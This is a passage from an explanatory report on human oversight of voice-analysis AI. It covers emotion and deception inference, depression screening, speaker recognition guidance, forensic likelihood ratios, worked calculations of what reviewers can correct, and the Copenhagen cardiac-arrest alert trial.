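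The "unavailable" label may be the most useful for oversight, because some software silently substitutes a default when data are missing, and a reviewer could easily mistake a default "neutral" for a finding that the caller was calm. But the labels don't show that the results are accurate. Caption Studio's developers have so far checked their scoring program on hand-worked examples, not on a large collection of real recordings, and they have not yet built the audit logging that regulated organisations would need.

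They refuse to score deception, credibility or trustworthiness. They argue that no system should score deception from speech alone, because no acoustic feature has proved to be a reliable, general sign of lying. They do allow security staff to treat an acoustic anomaly as a cue for further human review, but an airport officer might take "anomaly" to mean "possible lie".

### Health flags and consent

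Rodrigo and Duñabeitia (2025), in *Listening to the Mind*, favour wider use of voice biomarkers in medicine, with a person confirming the result. They recommend that systems report their uncertainty, flag only "elevated risk" and refer the user to a human. They cite a study that detected stress with 70% accuracy, so three in ten results were wrong, and they worry about stigma. "Elevated risk" is more careful than "depressed", but without a number a doctor can't tell whether the risk has risen from 5% to 6% or from 5% to 50%.

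Rodrigo and Duñabeitia want developers to establish three things before clinicians use a voice feature: that the equipment records the sound correctly, that the feature measures what it is meant to measure in people, and that it adds diagnostic or prognostic value. They also ask developers to publish a confusion matrix, a table showing how many cases and non-cases the system classified correctly and incorrectly. Clinicians could use it to estimate what mistakes to expect.

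In *Advancing vocal biomarkers and voice AI in healthcare*, Bélisle-Pipon, Toghranegar and Powell (2026) call for public model cards that describe the languages and demographic groups a model covers. They also want researchers to treat usability as a main outcome. They discuss a trial of one recording app in which participants asked for help in 41% of the tasks they completed successfully. A clinic that plans to have patients record themselves at home should probably expect similar difficulties.

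Speakers at a 2025 conference on voice AI were particularly worried about ambient scribes, because these record continuously and can supply data for purposes other than the clinical note. *Translating AI research into reality*, a summary of the conference by Salvi Cruz, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026), describes calls for human oversight, more specific consent and openness about reuse. The summary is weak evidence of how widely the speakers agreed, because software transcribed the sessions and ChatGPT identified the themes, with no reported check against the recordings.

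### Speaker identity and the power to suspend

The UK Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *Briefing note on the ethical issues arising from the public sector use* (2025) covers software that recognises people by their voices. It does not cover emotion or truthfulness. The group, which advises the Home Office, took evidence from police, academics, companies and HMRC, the UK tax authority.

HMRC introduced voice login in 2017. Callers enrolled by repeating "my voice is my password" up to five times, but HMRC had not explicitly asked for their consent. The data-protection regulator upheld a complaint, and by May 2019 HMRC had deleted five million records. Under a new process that HMRC is considering, an adviser would explain the system and transfer callers to enrolment only if they clearly agreed. A person is useful at this stage because she can answer questions and notice confusion.

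The group makes six recommendations:

- Developers or operators should demonstrate that the system is free of bias, through its training data or inclusive testing.
- Organisations should treat any recording that voice recognition could use as biometric data.
- Trained people should oversee the whole system and be able to intervene easily and immediately.
- Operators should continuously check for fake voices, and suspend the system if they cannot detect them reliably.
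- An independent ethics group should assess accuracy and oversee use.
- An independent regulator should have power over public and private users.

The suspension rule addresses a weakness in human review. If a criminal uses a convincing clone of a customer's voice, the adviser hears the right voice and sees a successful match on her screen. Nothing seems wrong, so being able to intervene quickly does not help her. She would need a separate check, such as a call back to a known number, and the organisation would need to test its system regularly with new fakes.

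The requirement to show that a model has no bias against any group is harder to meet. A test can show that differences between the groups it includes are below a certain size, but it cannot rule out differences in groups that nobody tested. A more practical rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the operator to name the groups for which it lacks enough data.

### IEEE 7014 and developers' usage policies

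IEEE, the international engineers' association, published standard 7014 in 2024. It covers "emulated empathy", which includes systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. It therefore applies to a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words, which falls outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition. The standard mainly addresses the ethical decisions people make when designing, building and using these systems. A deployer could use it to organise that work and show that it was done, but conformity would not establish that a particular "sad" label was correct.

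Developers of general-purpose models set conditions in their usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars customers from inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bars them from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as employment and medicine, without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review certain high-risk outputs for consumers and restricts emotion recognition to medical and safety purposes.

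Developers' policies are part of their contracts with customers, so customers have more reason to follow them than to follow suggestions in a research paper. A developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but it may never learn that a recruiter pasted interview transcripts into a model and skimmed the results.

Developers can also remove a feature. In 2022 Microsoft, where most of Hernandez's co-authors worked, announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its general face-analysis service. It cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalising across people and uses. Both reasons also apply to voices.

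### Forensic voice comparison

Forensic examiners do much of their oversight before the software produces a result. Suppose police have recordings of a threatening phone call and of an interview with a suspect, and want to know how strongly the recordings support the claim that the same man is speaking in both.

The examiner first checks whether the recordings are suitable. She listens for other speakers and considers the amount of speech, the noise, the telephone compression and the language. If a call contains only four shouted words over traffic, she may decline the comparison.

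She then chooses the relevant population, meaning the people who could plausibly have made the call if the suspect did not. If the caller sounds like an adult man from Glasgow, she needs recordings of other men with similar accents. Comparing the voices with those of speakers from across Britain would make the suspect seem unusually close to the caller, when the two might share little more than an accent.

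Next the examiner validates the system on pairs of recordings for which she knows whether the speaker is the same. Each pair consists of one telephone call and one interview, as in the case, with similar noise and duration. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of testing. Good results on clean studio recordings would not be enough. If the system performs badly under the conditions of the case, the examiner should not use it.

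Many modern systems express the result as a likelihood ratio:

**Likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the same person spoke ÷ probability of the evidence if someone else in the relevant population spoke**

A ratio of 200 means the evidence is 200 times as probable if the suspect made the call as if someone else did. It does not mean the odds are 200 to 1 that he made it. If the suspect was one of 5,000 equally likely callers before the comparison, the odds that he made the call would be 200 to 4,999 afterwards, a probability of about 4%. If other evidence reduced the plausible callers to ten, including him, the same ratio would make him by far the most likely. The examiner reports only the ratio because the court has to weigh that other evidence.

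Validation can also measure how misleading the likelihood ratios (LRs) are. One common measure assigns a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/LR) to each same-speaker pair and log₂(1 + LR) to each different-speaker pair. The score is the mean of the two groups' average penalties. A ratio of 200 receives a penalty of 0.007 if the speakers are the same, but 7.65 if they are different. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 provides no information and scores exactly 1, so examiners want a score well below that.

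The examiner also has to be careful about overriding the software by ear. If she changes the ratio after listening, the software's test results no longer show how accurate her final opinion is. She would need to test the whole procedure, including her own judgement.

This takes too long for an emergency call, but a deployer could adopt parts of it. A bank, for example, could validate voice login on its own telephone lines, define the conditions under which it works and send callers outside those conditions to another identity check. UK courts have little experience of automated comparison yet. In the examples the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group found, the experts had relied on human recognition.

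### Can review repair an invalid inference?

Examiners can validate speaker comparison in this way, but many emotion and deception systems have no agreed answers to test against. People disagree about whether anyone should use such systems even under careful review.

Hernandez and colleagues would permit contested inferences in some consequential settings if an expert interprets them. An expert can know things that the software doesn't, such as that a patient always speaks quietly or that a fire alarm interrupted an interview answer. People also judge emotions from voices without software, often badly and without any record. On this view, a logged prediction that someone can question might be an improvement.

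Others want to prohibit the inference. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, called for a ban on emotion recognition in important decisions about people's lives and opportunities. The EU's data-protection authorities took a similar position in 2021, with exceptions for some uses such as health and research. *What the Waveform Knows* applies the same reasoning to deception scores from speech. If the sound does not reveal whether someone is lying, a reviewer cannot find out by looking at the score more carefully.

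The value of human review depends largely on whether the reviewer has another way to check the system's output. A clinician can reject a false depression flag after asking the patient about sleep, mood and loss of interest. An interviewer who sees "low enthusiasm" beside an applicant's name has no equivalent test, so she could be unable to tell whether the label is wrong even with an hour to review it, excellent training and full authority to ignore it.

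Using a weak signal to decide whom to look at first also burdens the people selected, even if, as supporters of review might reply, a person makes the real decision. Suppose customs officers search passengers whose voices show "stress", and the measure has no relation to smuggling. Even if every search is fair, the officers would do no better than if they chose passengers at random. They could do worse, because the software might repeatedly select people who stutter or are afraid of flying, while a lottery would spread the searches evenly.

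The case for refusal is therefore strongest for deception scores, and for emotion scores that count against an applicant or employee. Human review is easier to defend where a sound independent examination follows each flag and a false flag does the person little harm. Depression screening could meet those conditions if it finds enough additional cases to justify the false flags.

### An illustration: a clinic that screens for depression

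The following clinic is invented. Its procedure combines several of the recommendations above with some details that the guidelines leave open.

A general practice wants to find patients with undiagnosed depression. Its manager learns from the model card that the supplier tested the software on English speakers aged 18 to 65, so the practice decides not to score anyone else. For two months it runs the software without showing staff the results, while doctors interview volunteers in the usual way. The practice learns the error rates for its own patients and microphones, and sets a threshold before the launch.

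A 52-year-old teacher comes in for a blood-pressure check. The nurse explains that software can look for signs of depression in a short recording, and asks her to describe in her own words what will happen to the recording. She may refuse and keep her appointment, or withdraw her consent later. The practice also has an ambient scribe but doesn't screen its recordings for depression, because a patient who agrees to automated notes has not agreed to a mental-health test.

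She agrees and talks for a minute about her weekend. The software checks for background noise, a second voice and too little speech. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues describe research in which one measure of voice quality needed about 50 words to become reliable. The practice uses 50 words as its minimum, but would raise it if its own tests showed that the depression model needed more. If a recording fails these checks, the screen shows "unavailable", never "low risk", and the nurse offers a questionnaire.

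The teacher's recording passes, and her score is above the threshold. The system logs the audio, score, threshold and software version, then adds her name to an interview list under the heading "elevated risk". The doctor's version of the list has no headings or scores, and it includes some randomly chosen patients whom the software did not flag. This way, the doctor doesn't know why any particular patient is on the list, and the practice can find cases the software missed.

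In the interview, the teacher describes good sleep, normal energy and no loss of interest. She is hoarse because she has been shouting over a noisy class. The doctor writes "no evidence of depression; voice strain from work" before opening the score. If the score changed the doctor's mind, she would have to add a second entry with her reason and leave the first one visible. It doesn't, so she closes the flag.

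Three months later, the teacher finds "elevated depression risk" in a letter to her employer's occupational-health doctor. She complains, and a manager who had no part in her care checks the log. He discovers that closing a flag removes it from the doctor's screen but not from the letter template. The practice sends a correction, apologises and searches for other letters with the same mistake. The teacher also asks it to delete her recording. The practice keeps the audio until it has resolved the complaint, then deletes it but keeps the doctor's reasons.

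In the autumn the practice buys new microphones. Within two weeks the share of patients flagged rises from 12% to 27%, but the interviews reveal no more depression than before. The equipment is a plausible cause, since Rodrigo and Duñabeitia note that some voice measurements vary with the microphone and the room. The practice had decided in advance to stop using the software if the share of patients flagged doubled, and any nurse may switch it off without asking the manager. The nurse on duty switches it off, and patients go back to the questionnaire.

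The manager will not restart the software until it passes the original two-month test with the new microphones. He also offers the questionnaire to everyone the software has cleared since the change, because the fault may have caused it to miss some cases as well as flag false ones.

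## Calculating what a human reviewer can correct

Deployment guidelines often include an instruction to have a person check each alert, but rarely an estimate of how many errors this would remove. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate and shows which errors a reviewer cannot correct.

### Adding a nurse to a voice alert

All the figures in this example are invented. A hospital runs an advice line for patients recovering from surgery, and software flags calls from patients who may have a serious infection. The line receives 10,000 calls, each from a different patient, and 100 of the patients (1%) have a serious infection. As in the earlier emergency-call example, the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly flags 80 infected patients and wrongly flags 990 others, so about 7.5% of its 1,070 flags are correct.

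A nurse reviews every flag and decides whether to call the patient in for an examination. She keeps 90% of the true flags and dismisses 70% of the false ones.

| | Infected patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who calls | 100 | 9,900 |
| Software flags | 80 | 990 |
| Nurse keeps the flag | 72 | 297 |
| Nurse dismisses the flag | 8 | 693 |
| Software does not flag | 20 | 8,910 |

About 19.5% of the patients the reviewer calls in have an infection, compared with 7.5% if the hospital had called in everyone the software flagged. Her review saves 693 people an unnecessary trip, but she dismisses eight infected patients. Ignoring the time she spends, her review does more good than harm only if wrongly dismissing one infected patient does less harm than about 87 unnecessary trips (693 ÷ 8), which is far from obvious for an infection that can kill within days.

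The same calculation works for any alert. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the system's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. Let *k* be the share of true flags that the reviewer keeps, and *d* the share of false flags that she dismisses. Then:

**Positive predictive value before review = bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)(1 − c)]**

**Positive predictive value after review = bsk ÷ [bsk + (1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)]**

**Combined sensitivity = s × k**

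**Combined specificity = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − d)**

In the example, the software and the nurse together have a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 97%.

Review multiplies the odds that a flag is true by *k* ÷ (1 − *d*), which is a likelihood ratio like the one used in forensic voice comparison. The nurse's ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, so the odds triple from 80:990 to 72:297. If she approved every flag, her ratio would be 1 and her review would change nothing. Her ratio would also be 1 if she tossed a coin for each flag. The hospital would then call in half as many people, but the share with an infection would still be 7.5%, and she would have dismissed 40 infected patients.

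### Missed cases and working hours

The combined sensitivity is *s* multiplied by *k*, and *k* cannot exceed 1, so a reviewer who sees only flagged calls cannot raise sensitivity above the software's own. Even a perfect nurse, who kept all 80 true flags and dismissed all 990 false ones, would miss 20 infected patients because the software did not flag their calls. Those patients account for about one in every 447 of the 8,930 unflagged calls.

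At five minutes per flag, 1,070 reviews take about 89 hours, or 74 minutes for each infected patient she calls in. Listening to all the unflagged calls would take another 744 hours, or 37 hours for each of the 20 missed infections. If her accuracy were the same on those calls, she would find 18 of them but also call in 2,673 people without an infection.

A random sample takes less work, but it may have to be larger than a manager expects. If the hospital checked 300 unflagged calls, there would be about an even chance that none of them came from an infected patient, and the quality team could wrongly conclude that the software was missing nobody. To have a 95% chance of including at least one infected patient, the hospital would need to check about 1,240 calls, which would take over 100 hours.

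In this case the hospital can do better by checking its list of patients later treated for an infection to see whose calls raised no flag. That would find nearly all the missed cases in an afternoon. It works because an infection eventually leaves a record that doesn't depend on the software.

### Changing the threshold

The hospital could also lower the score at which the software raises a flag. This table uses the same patients and nurse, and adds two hypothetical thresholds.

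| Threshold | Sensitivity and specificity | Flags to review | Hours | Infected patients called in | Others called in | Infected patients missed or dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90%, 70% | 3,060 | 255 | 81 | 891 | 19 |
| Middle | 80%, 90% | 1,070 | 89 | 72 | 297 | 28 |
| High | 60%, 98% | 258 | 22 | 54 | 59 | 46 |

The low threshold finds nine more infected patients than the middle one, but it takes 166 more hours and leads to 594 more unnecessary trips. The table's figures hold only if the nurse is as careful with 3,060 flags as with 1,070. If the extra work reduced the share of true flags she keeps from 90% to 80%, she would call in 72 infected patients, the same number as at the middle threshold.

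Workloads like this are a common complaint about oversight in practice. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that the people who check algorithms' decisions "are on a tight schedule" and "have many cases to review". The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reproduces his remarks.

A deployer that judges reviewers only by positive predictive value will favour those who dismiss too many flags. At the middle threshold, a nurse who dismissed 90% of false flags and 40% of true ones would raise that value to about 33%, compared with the first nurse's 19.5%, but she would also turn away 32 of the 80 infected patients the software had flagged.

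### Why a reviewer needs other evidence

The nurse's accuracy in the example was an assumption. In practice, it depends mostly on what she can find out. The calls she reviews are also difficult, because something in each one has already caused the software to make an error.

If 600 of the 990 false flags come from patients who are breathless for a harmless reason, such as having just climbed the stairs, a nurse who only replays the recording hears the same breathlessness. She might dismiss 10% of those flags, along with 90% of the other 390. That leaves 579 false flags instead of 297, and only 11% of the patients she calls in have an infection. If she rings the patients back and asks them to take their temperature, she has evidence that is in neither the recording nor the score, and she can dismiss many more of the false flags.

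If the reviewer reads the score first and tends to keep a flag because the score is high, she is partly counting the same evidence twice. Measuring how strongly people do this requires experiments, such as the randomised trial of cardiac-arrest alerts with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen.

Calculating *k* and *d* requires patient outcomes as well as an audit trail. The hospital's log would record that the nurse kept 369 flags and dismissed 701, but the totals would be the same if she had kept only 8 of the true flags and 361 of the false ones. In that case, about 2% of the patients she called in would have an infection, and her review would be worse than none. The hospital can rule this out by checking the patients' test results.

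A call centre that uses an emotion score has no test results to check the scores against. If a supervisor keeps 369 of 1,070 "angry" flags, nobody can say how many of those callers were angry, so *k* and *d* cannot be measured. The calculation therefore cannot show that review reduces errors here.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed tools look acceptable without fixing them, and help suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

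Suppose a benefits office wants to buy software that scores claimants' voices for signs of fraud. Critics object that nobody has shown the scores to be valid. The office promises that an official will review each score, which makes the objection much less persuasive even though the scores are no more valid. The official can't tell which scores are wrong, so she approves most of them. When a claimant wrongly loses her income, the supplier says it only sold advice, the office says it followed its policy, and the official gets the blame.

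Something similar could happen with the advice line, where the software at least has some value. A hospital board would probably hesitate over an alert that is wrong more than nine times in ten. It may be more comfortable knowing that a nurse checks every alert, even though four in five of the patients she calls in have no infection and 28 of the 100 infected patients still go unnoticed.

Green's survey was about governments, but the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an op-ed in which he gave companies the same warning. The warning applies even to "meaningful" human involvement, the standard that regulators often use to distinguish real review from a formality. It matters more because of data-protection law, since under GDPR Article 22 and California's rules, involving a human reviewer can exempt a decision from the safeguards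 for automated ones.

Green would move the main burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review and approve that justification through a democratic process. Before giving any claimant a fraud score, the benefits office would have to test whether officials could identify wrong scores. Green notes that such tests need an outcome that people can validly measure. A proposal to score claimants' emotions would probably fail that requirement.

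### Replies to Green

One reply is that people do sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites the staff of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the wrong risk scores a faulty system gave them. They had also heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, so like the nurse with a temperature reading, they had other information to check it against.

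Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, acknowledge the evidence against human oversight and ask what would make it effective. They set out four conditions:

- Causal power: the reviewer can actually change what happens. The nurse can remove a patient from the list.
- Epistemic access: she can get the information she needs to judge the output.
- Self-control: she is in a fit state to decide and act on her own judgement. After six hours of flags she may not be.
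- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk to patients, not just clear the queue.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) studies how the reviewer's screen can support these conditions. It stresses that reviewers need sustained motivation as well as understanding and control.

Workplaces often fail to meet these conditions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help each unemployed person should get. Advisers could formally change its classifications, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The report also describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow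 recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS draws conclusions similar to Green's. It rejects using human oversight as a safety net to justify defective systems, and recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's advice, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola considers American public agencies, where a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard, and asks whether they preserve or quietly erode the practical conditions for human judgement.

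Another reply is that a weak reviewer is better than none. The nurse spares 693 people a trip, and removing her would not make the software more accurate. This is a good argument if the hospital is going to use the software anyway, but not if the hospital bought it because it was promised that a nurse would review the results.

Supporters also value human review for reasons other than accuracy. A claimant may want to explain herself to a person and to know who is accountable for the decision. These are reasons to give her a hearing, which the office can do without scoring her voice first.

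Green's alternative has difficulties too. The people who approve a system can also be wrong. Public approval takes time and does not make an invalid score valid. A private recruiter has no voters to consult, so a regulator would have to take the voters' place.

In most of these replies, Green's critics concede a good deal to him, since few of them would defend a policy that adds a human reviewer without checking that the review works. They still dispute who has to show that it works, and when. Green would make the agency do so before it adopts the system. The EU's AI Act requires competent reviewers with the authority to act, but does not clearly require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

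### A framework for checking recorded interviews

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for organising oversight, developed after a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways of doing this. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires them to rely on the AI when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

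The invented nurse shows how hard it can be to say whether a team has achieved synergy. If she reviewed all 10,000 calls herself with the same accuracy, she would call in 90 infected patients and 2,970 others, taking 833 hours. With the software, she calls in 72 infected patients and 297 others in 89 hours. The team raises far fewer false alarms but misses 18 more infections, so which is better depends on how much worse a missed infection is than an unnecessary trip.

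Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signs of trouble. The reviewer must have access to the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention she can carry out in the time available.

One worked example is a system that assesses recorded job interviews. Applicants film themselves answering questions, software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person from 0 to 100% for how well they fit the job. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, and they are even less accurate if the applicant's first language is not English. The software might transcribe "I managed the ward" as "I damaged the ward", which could lower the applicant's score. Applicants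 have raised similar concerns in real hiring disputes.

The hiring manager decides whether each applicant's score is usable. A warning tool shows her the audio quality and the word error rate of the transcript, and she listens for accents or dialects that may have caused problems. If she has doubts, she ignores the score and assesses the applicant herself.

The warning tool may be harder to build than this suggests, because there is no correct transcript of a new interview to count errors against. The tool would have to estimate the error rate, perhaps from the recogniser's confidence, which could be misleading for the very accents the recogniser handles badly. Having a person transcribe a short part of each interview would be more reliable, but would take staff time.

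**Group-level checks.** A technician watches a dashboard of performance and fairness measures, including changes in each group's scores. She can warn the others or stop the evaluation model. Compliance officers decide whether the problems that others report are fairness issues. They suggest fixes and can also stop the model.

These checks can reveal a pattern that no single interview would show, but they need enough people. Suppose a company invites 20% of its applicants. It would be expected to invite 6 of the 30 whose first language is not English, but it invites only 3. Even if the system treated everyone equally, a result that low would occur about one time in eight. The technician would therefore need to combine several rounds of hiring, and the company would have to know applicants' first languages. The technician would also need to rule out a real difference in suitability, for example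 by having trained interviewers rate a random selection of applicants from both groups without seeing the scores.

A reviewer who saw only the people the system recommended, and who judged everyone equally well, would not close such a gap. If the system recommended 80% of suitable native speakers and 50% of suitable non-native speakers, and she kept 90% of each, the company would invite 72% and 45%, which is the same ratio as before her review.

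Gaube and colleagues warn that errors may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time. With 600 applicants and 12 minutes of recorded answers each, the manager would need 120 hours to listen to everyone once. Listening only to the 90 whose audio triggered a warning would take 18 hours, but she would miss applicants with clear recordings and incorrect transcripts.

How long each check takes also depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS gives the example that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to decide whether the driver is breaking the law. Similarly, a manager can quickly confirm that an applicant said "managed", but needs longer to judge whether the whole answer shows leadership.

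In the example, the manager must also meet targets for finishing quickly, which discourage her from listening carefully. When the researchers filled in their template for this case, they also noticed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, and each might have assumed that the other would act. A company could reduce this risk by naming one person who must stop the model when a measure goes out of range.

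The company could use later job performance to check some of its invitations, but not its rejections, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Rejected applicants are like the hospital's unflagged calls, except that the company has no later records that would reveal its mistakes. It could get some of the missing evidence by interviewing a small random group of low-scoring applicants.

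Gaube and colleagues also filled in the template for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that it helped clarify responsibilities and expose problems, but did not measure whether organisations that use it make fewer harmful decisions.

### Automatic rules for when a person must look

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, focus on how an output moves through the software. In their example, after a consultation, a language model rewrites medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities or low vision. The design could also apply to notes from an ambient scribe, although their example does not analyse speech.

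1. The language model drafts the instructions within set rules and templates.
2. Automated checks measure how readable the draft is, whether it preserves the original meaning and whether its facts are consistent.
3. If a measure breaches its threshold, the system is very uncertain or the text includes a safety-critical passage, the draft goes to a person, who must review it before release.
4. The reviewer approves, rejects or corrects it and records her reasons.
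5. Supervisors watch the number of alerts, the share of drafts that go to review and the errors that keep recurring. They use these to adjust the thresholds and rules.

This design gives staff fewer outputs to examine than in the hiring example, where the manager has to decide for every applicant whether to trust the score. It also gives them a clear rule about when they must act and some independent evidence. If the dose is 50 mg in the draft instructions to the patient but 15 mg in the structured medication record, the software can detect the contradiction and the reviewer can see which number to check.

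The limit on sensitivity applies here too. A draft with a serious error that passes every check can reach the patient without review, and it will not appear in the supervisors' counts of alerts or corrections.

Jerry and colleagues describe the automated measures as ways to detect risk, not as final judgements, and say that researchers still need to test how well the measures match human judgement. They built the system but report no user study, so its actual rates of detection and correction are unknown.

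## Controlled experiments on people who receive AI output

The hospital example assumed that the nurse would keep 90% of the true flags. To find out what real people do, researchers have to show AI output to some of them, withhold it from others and compare the results. Few have done this with AI that analyses speech. The main exception is a Danish trial in which software found more cardiac arrests than emergency dispatchers did, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not clearly do better than those who didn't.

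### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the software at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. When they recognise a cardiac arrest, they send an ambulance and a doctor and talk the caller through chest compressions in the meantime.

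Every second during a live call, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. If the probability passed a fixed threshold, a random-number program assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the system recorded when the alert would have appeared but showed nothing. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but those who followed it were supposed to send the ambulance and the doctor immediately.

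Both groups therefore consisted of calls the software had flagged, and the same pool of dispatchers handled them. Only the alert differed.

Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls. It did not process a quarter of the calls received because its servers were too small and kept going down. The trial randomised 5,242 flagged calls, of which 4,283 were false alerts, with no matching case in the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. Blomberg and colleagues excluded those and another 305 calls, including some in which a bystander had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

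| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls with instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the P value was .15, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 15% of the time if the alerts had no effect. (A table in the paper prints 93.7% for the first group, but 296 of 318 is 93.1%.)

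The timing is perhaps more informative. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who saw none.

Dispatchers agreed with 93% of the correct alerts, but the group whose alerts were suppressed shows that they would have recognised almost all of those arrests anyway. Without that group, the trial would have looked like a success, and a manager with only the audit trail could easily conclude that the alerts were working.

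The alerts may still have helped. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for 356 calls in each group, enough to detect a 10-point improvement, but both groups fell short. An improvement that large was impossible anyway, because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, which left room for a gain of at most 9.5 points.

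The planned figure came from an earlier study, in which the software found about 10 percentage points more of all cardiac arrests than dispatchers did. But the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, most of which dispatchers could also recognise. Across all the calls the software processed, flagged or not, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests.

### What it would cost to heed every alert

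The trade-off is clearest across all 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest.

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |

These rates imply that dispatchers suspected an arrest in about 1,540 calls and were right in 860 of them. The software flagged about 5,300 calls, about 940 of them correctly. It found about 80 more arrests but raised roughly 3,700 more false alarms, because its specificity was slightly lower and fewer than 1% of calls involved an arrest.

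Many of the patients in the 4,283 false-alert calls were seriously ill with something other than cardiac arrest, so an ambulance sent after a false alert was not always wasted. Dispatchers had already sent the full emergency response to nearly two thirds of these patients. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had heeded every alert in the trial, including the suppressed ones, dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests (22 in the first group and 32 in the second) and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. This works out to about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised.

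Many people would accept that trade-off. According to The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?*, the chance of survival drops by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. Dispatchers who heeded the alerts would also have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner in the first group. But a patient may die even if the dispatcher recognises the arrest, and an ambulance sent unnecessarily can't go to anyone else in the meantime. The trial did not compare survival between the groups or measure delays to other patients. It also did not compare how many unnecessary ambulances dispatchers sent with and without the alerts, so the figure of 1,519 is a projection.

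The projection also assumes that dispatchers follow every alert, which would mean that the software, not the dispatcher, decides which patients get a cardiac-arrest response.

A dispatch centre could make a similar trade-off without any software. Dispatchers normally ask whether the patient is conscious, then whether the patient is breathing normally. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) describes a theoretical study of skipping the second question. Recognition would rise from 90% to 100%, but three times as many people without a cardiac arrest would receive a cardiac arrest response.

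### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to low compliance, and also discuss false alerts and training. The trial tested none of these explanations, because it randomised only whether the alert appeared.

Low compliance partly describes the result rather than explaining it. Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests despite a correct alert on the screen, and Blomberg and colleagues calculated after the trial what dispatchers would have gained by heeding the alerts. This doesn't show why the dispatchers didn't act on them. Some may not have noticed the alert, while others may have seen it but believed the caller, who said the patient was breathing.

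False alerts are a plausible reason. In the group that saw them, 2,122 of 2,581 alerts were false, so a dispatcher would have had good reason to become sceptical after a few weeks. Blomberg and colleagues recommend making the software more specific. A trial could test whether that helps by raising the alert threshold for some calls and checking whether dispatchers take the rarer alerts more seriously.

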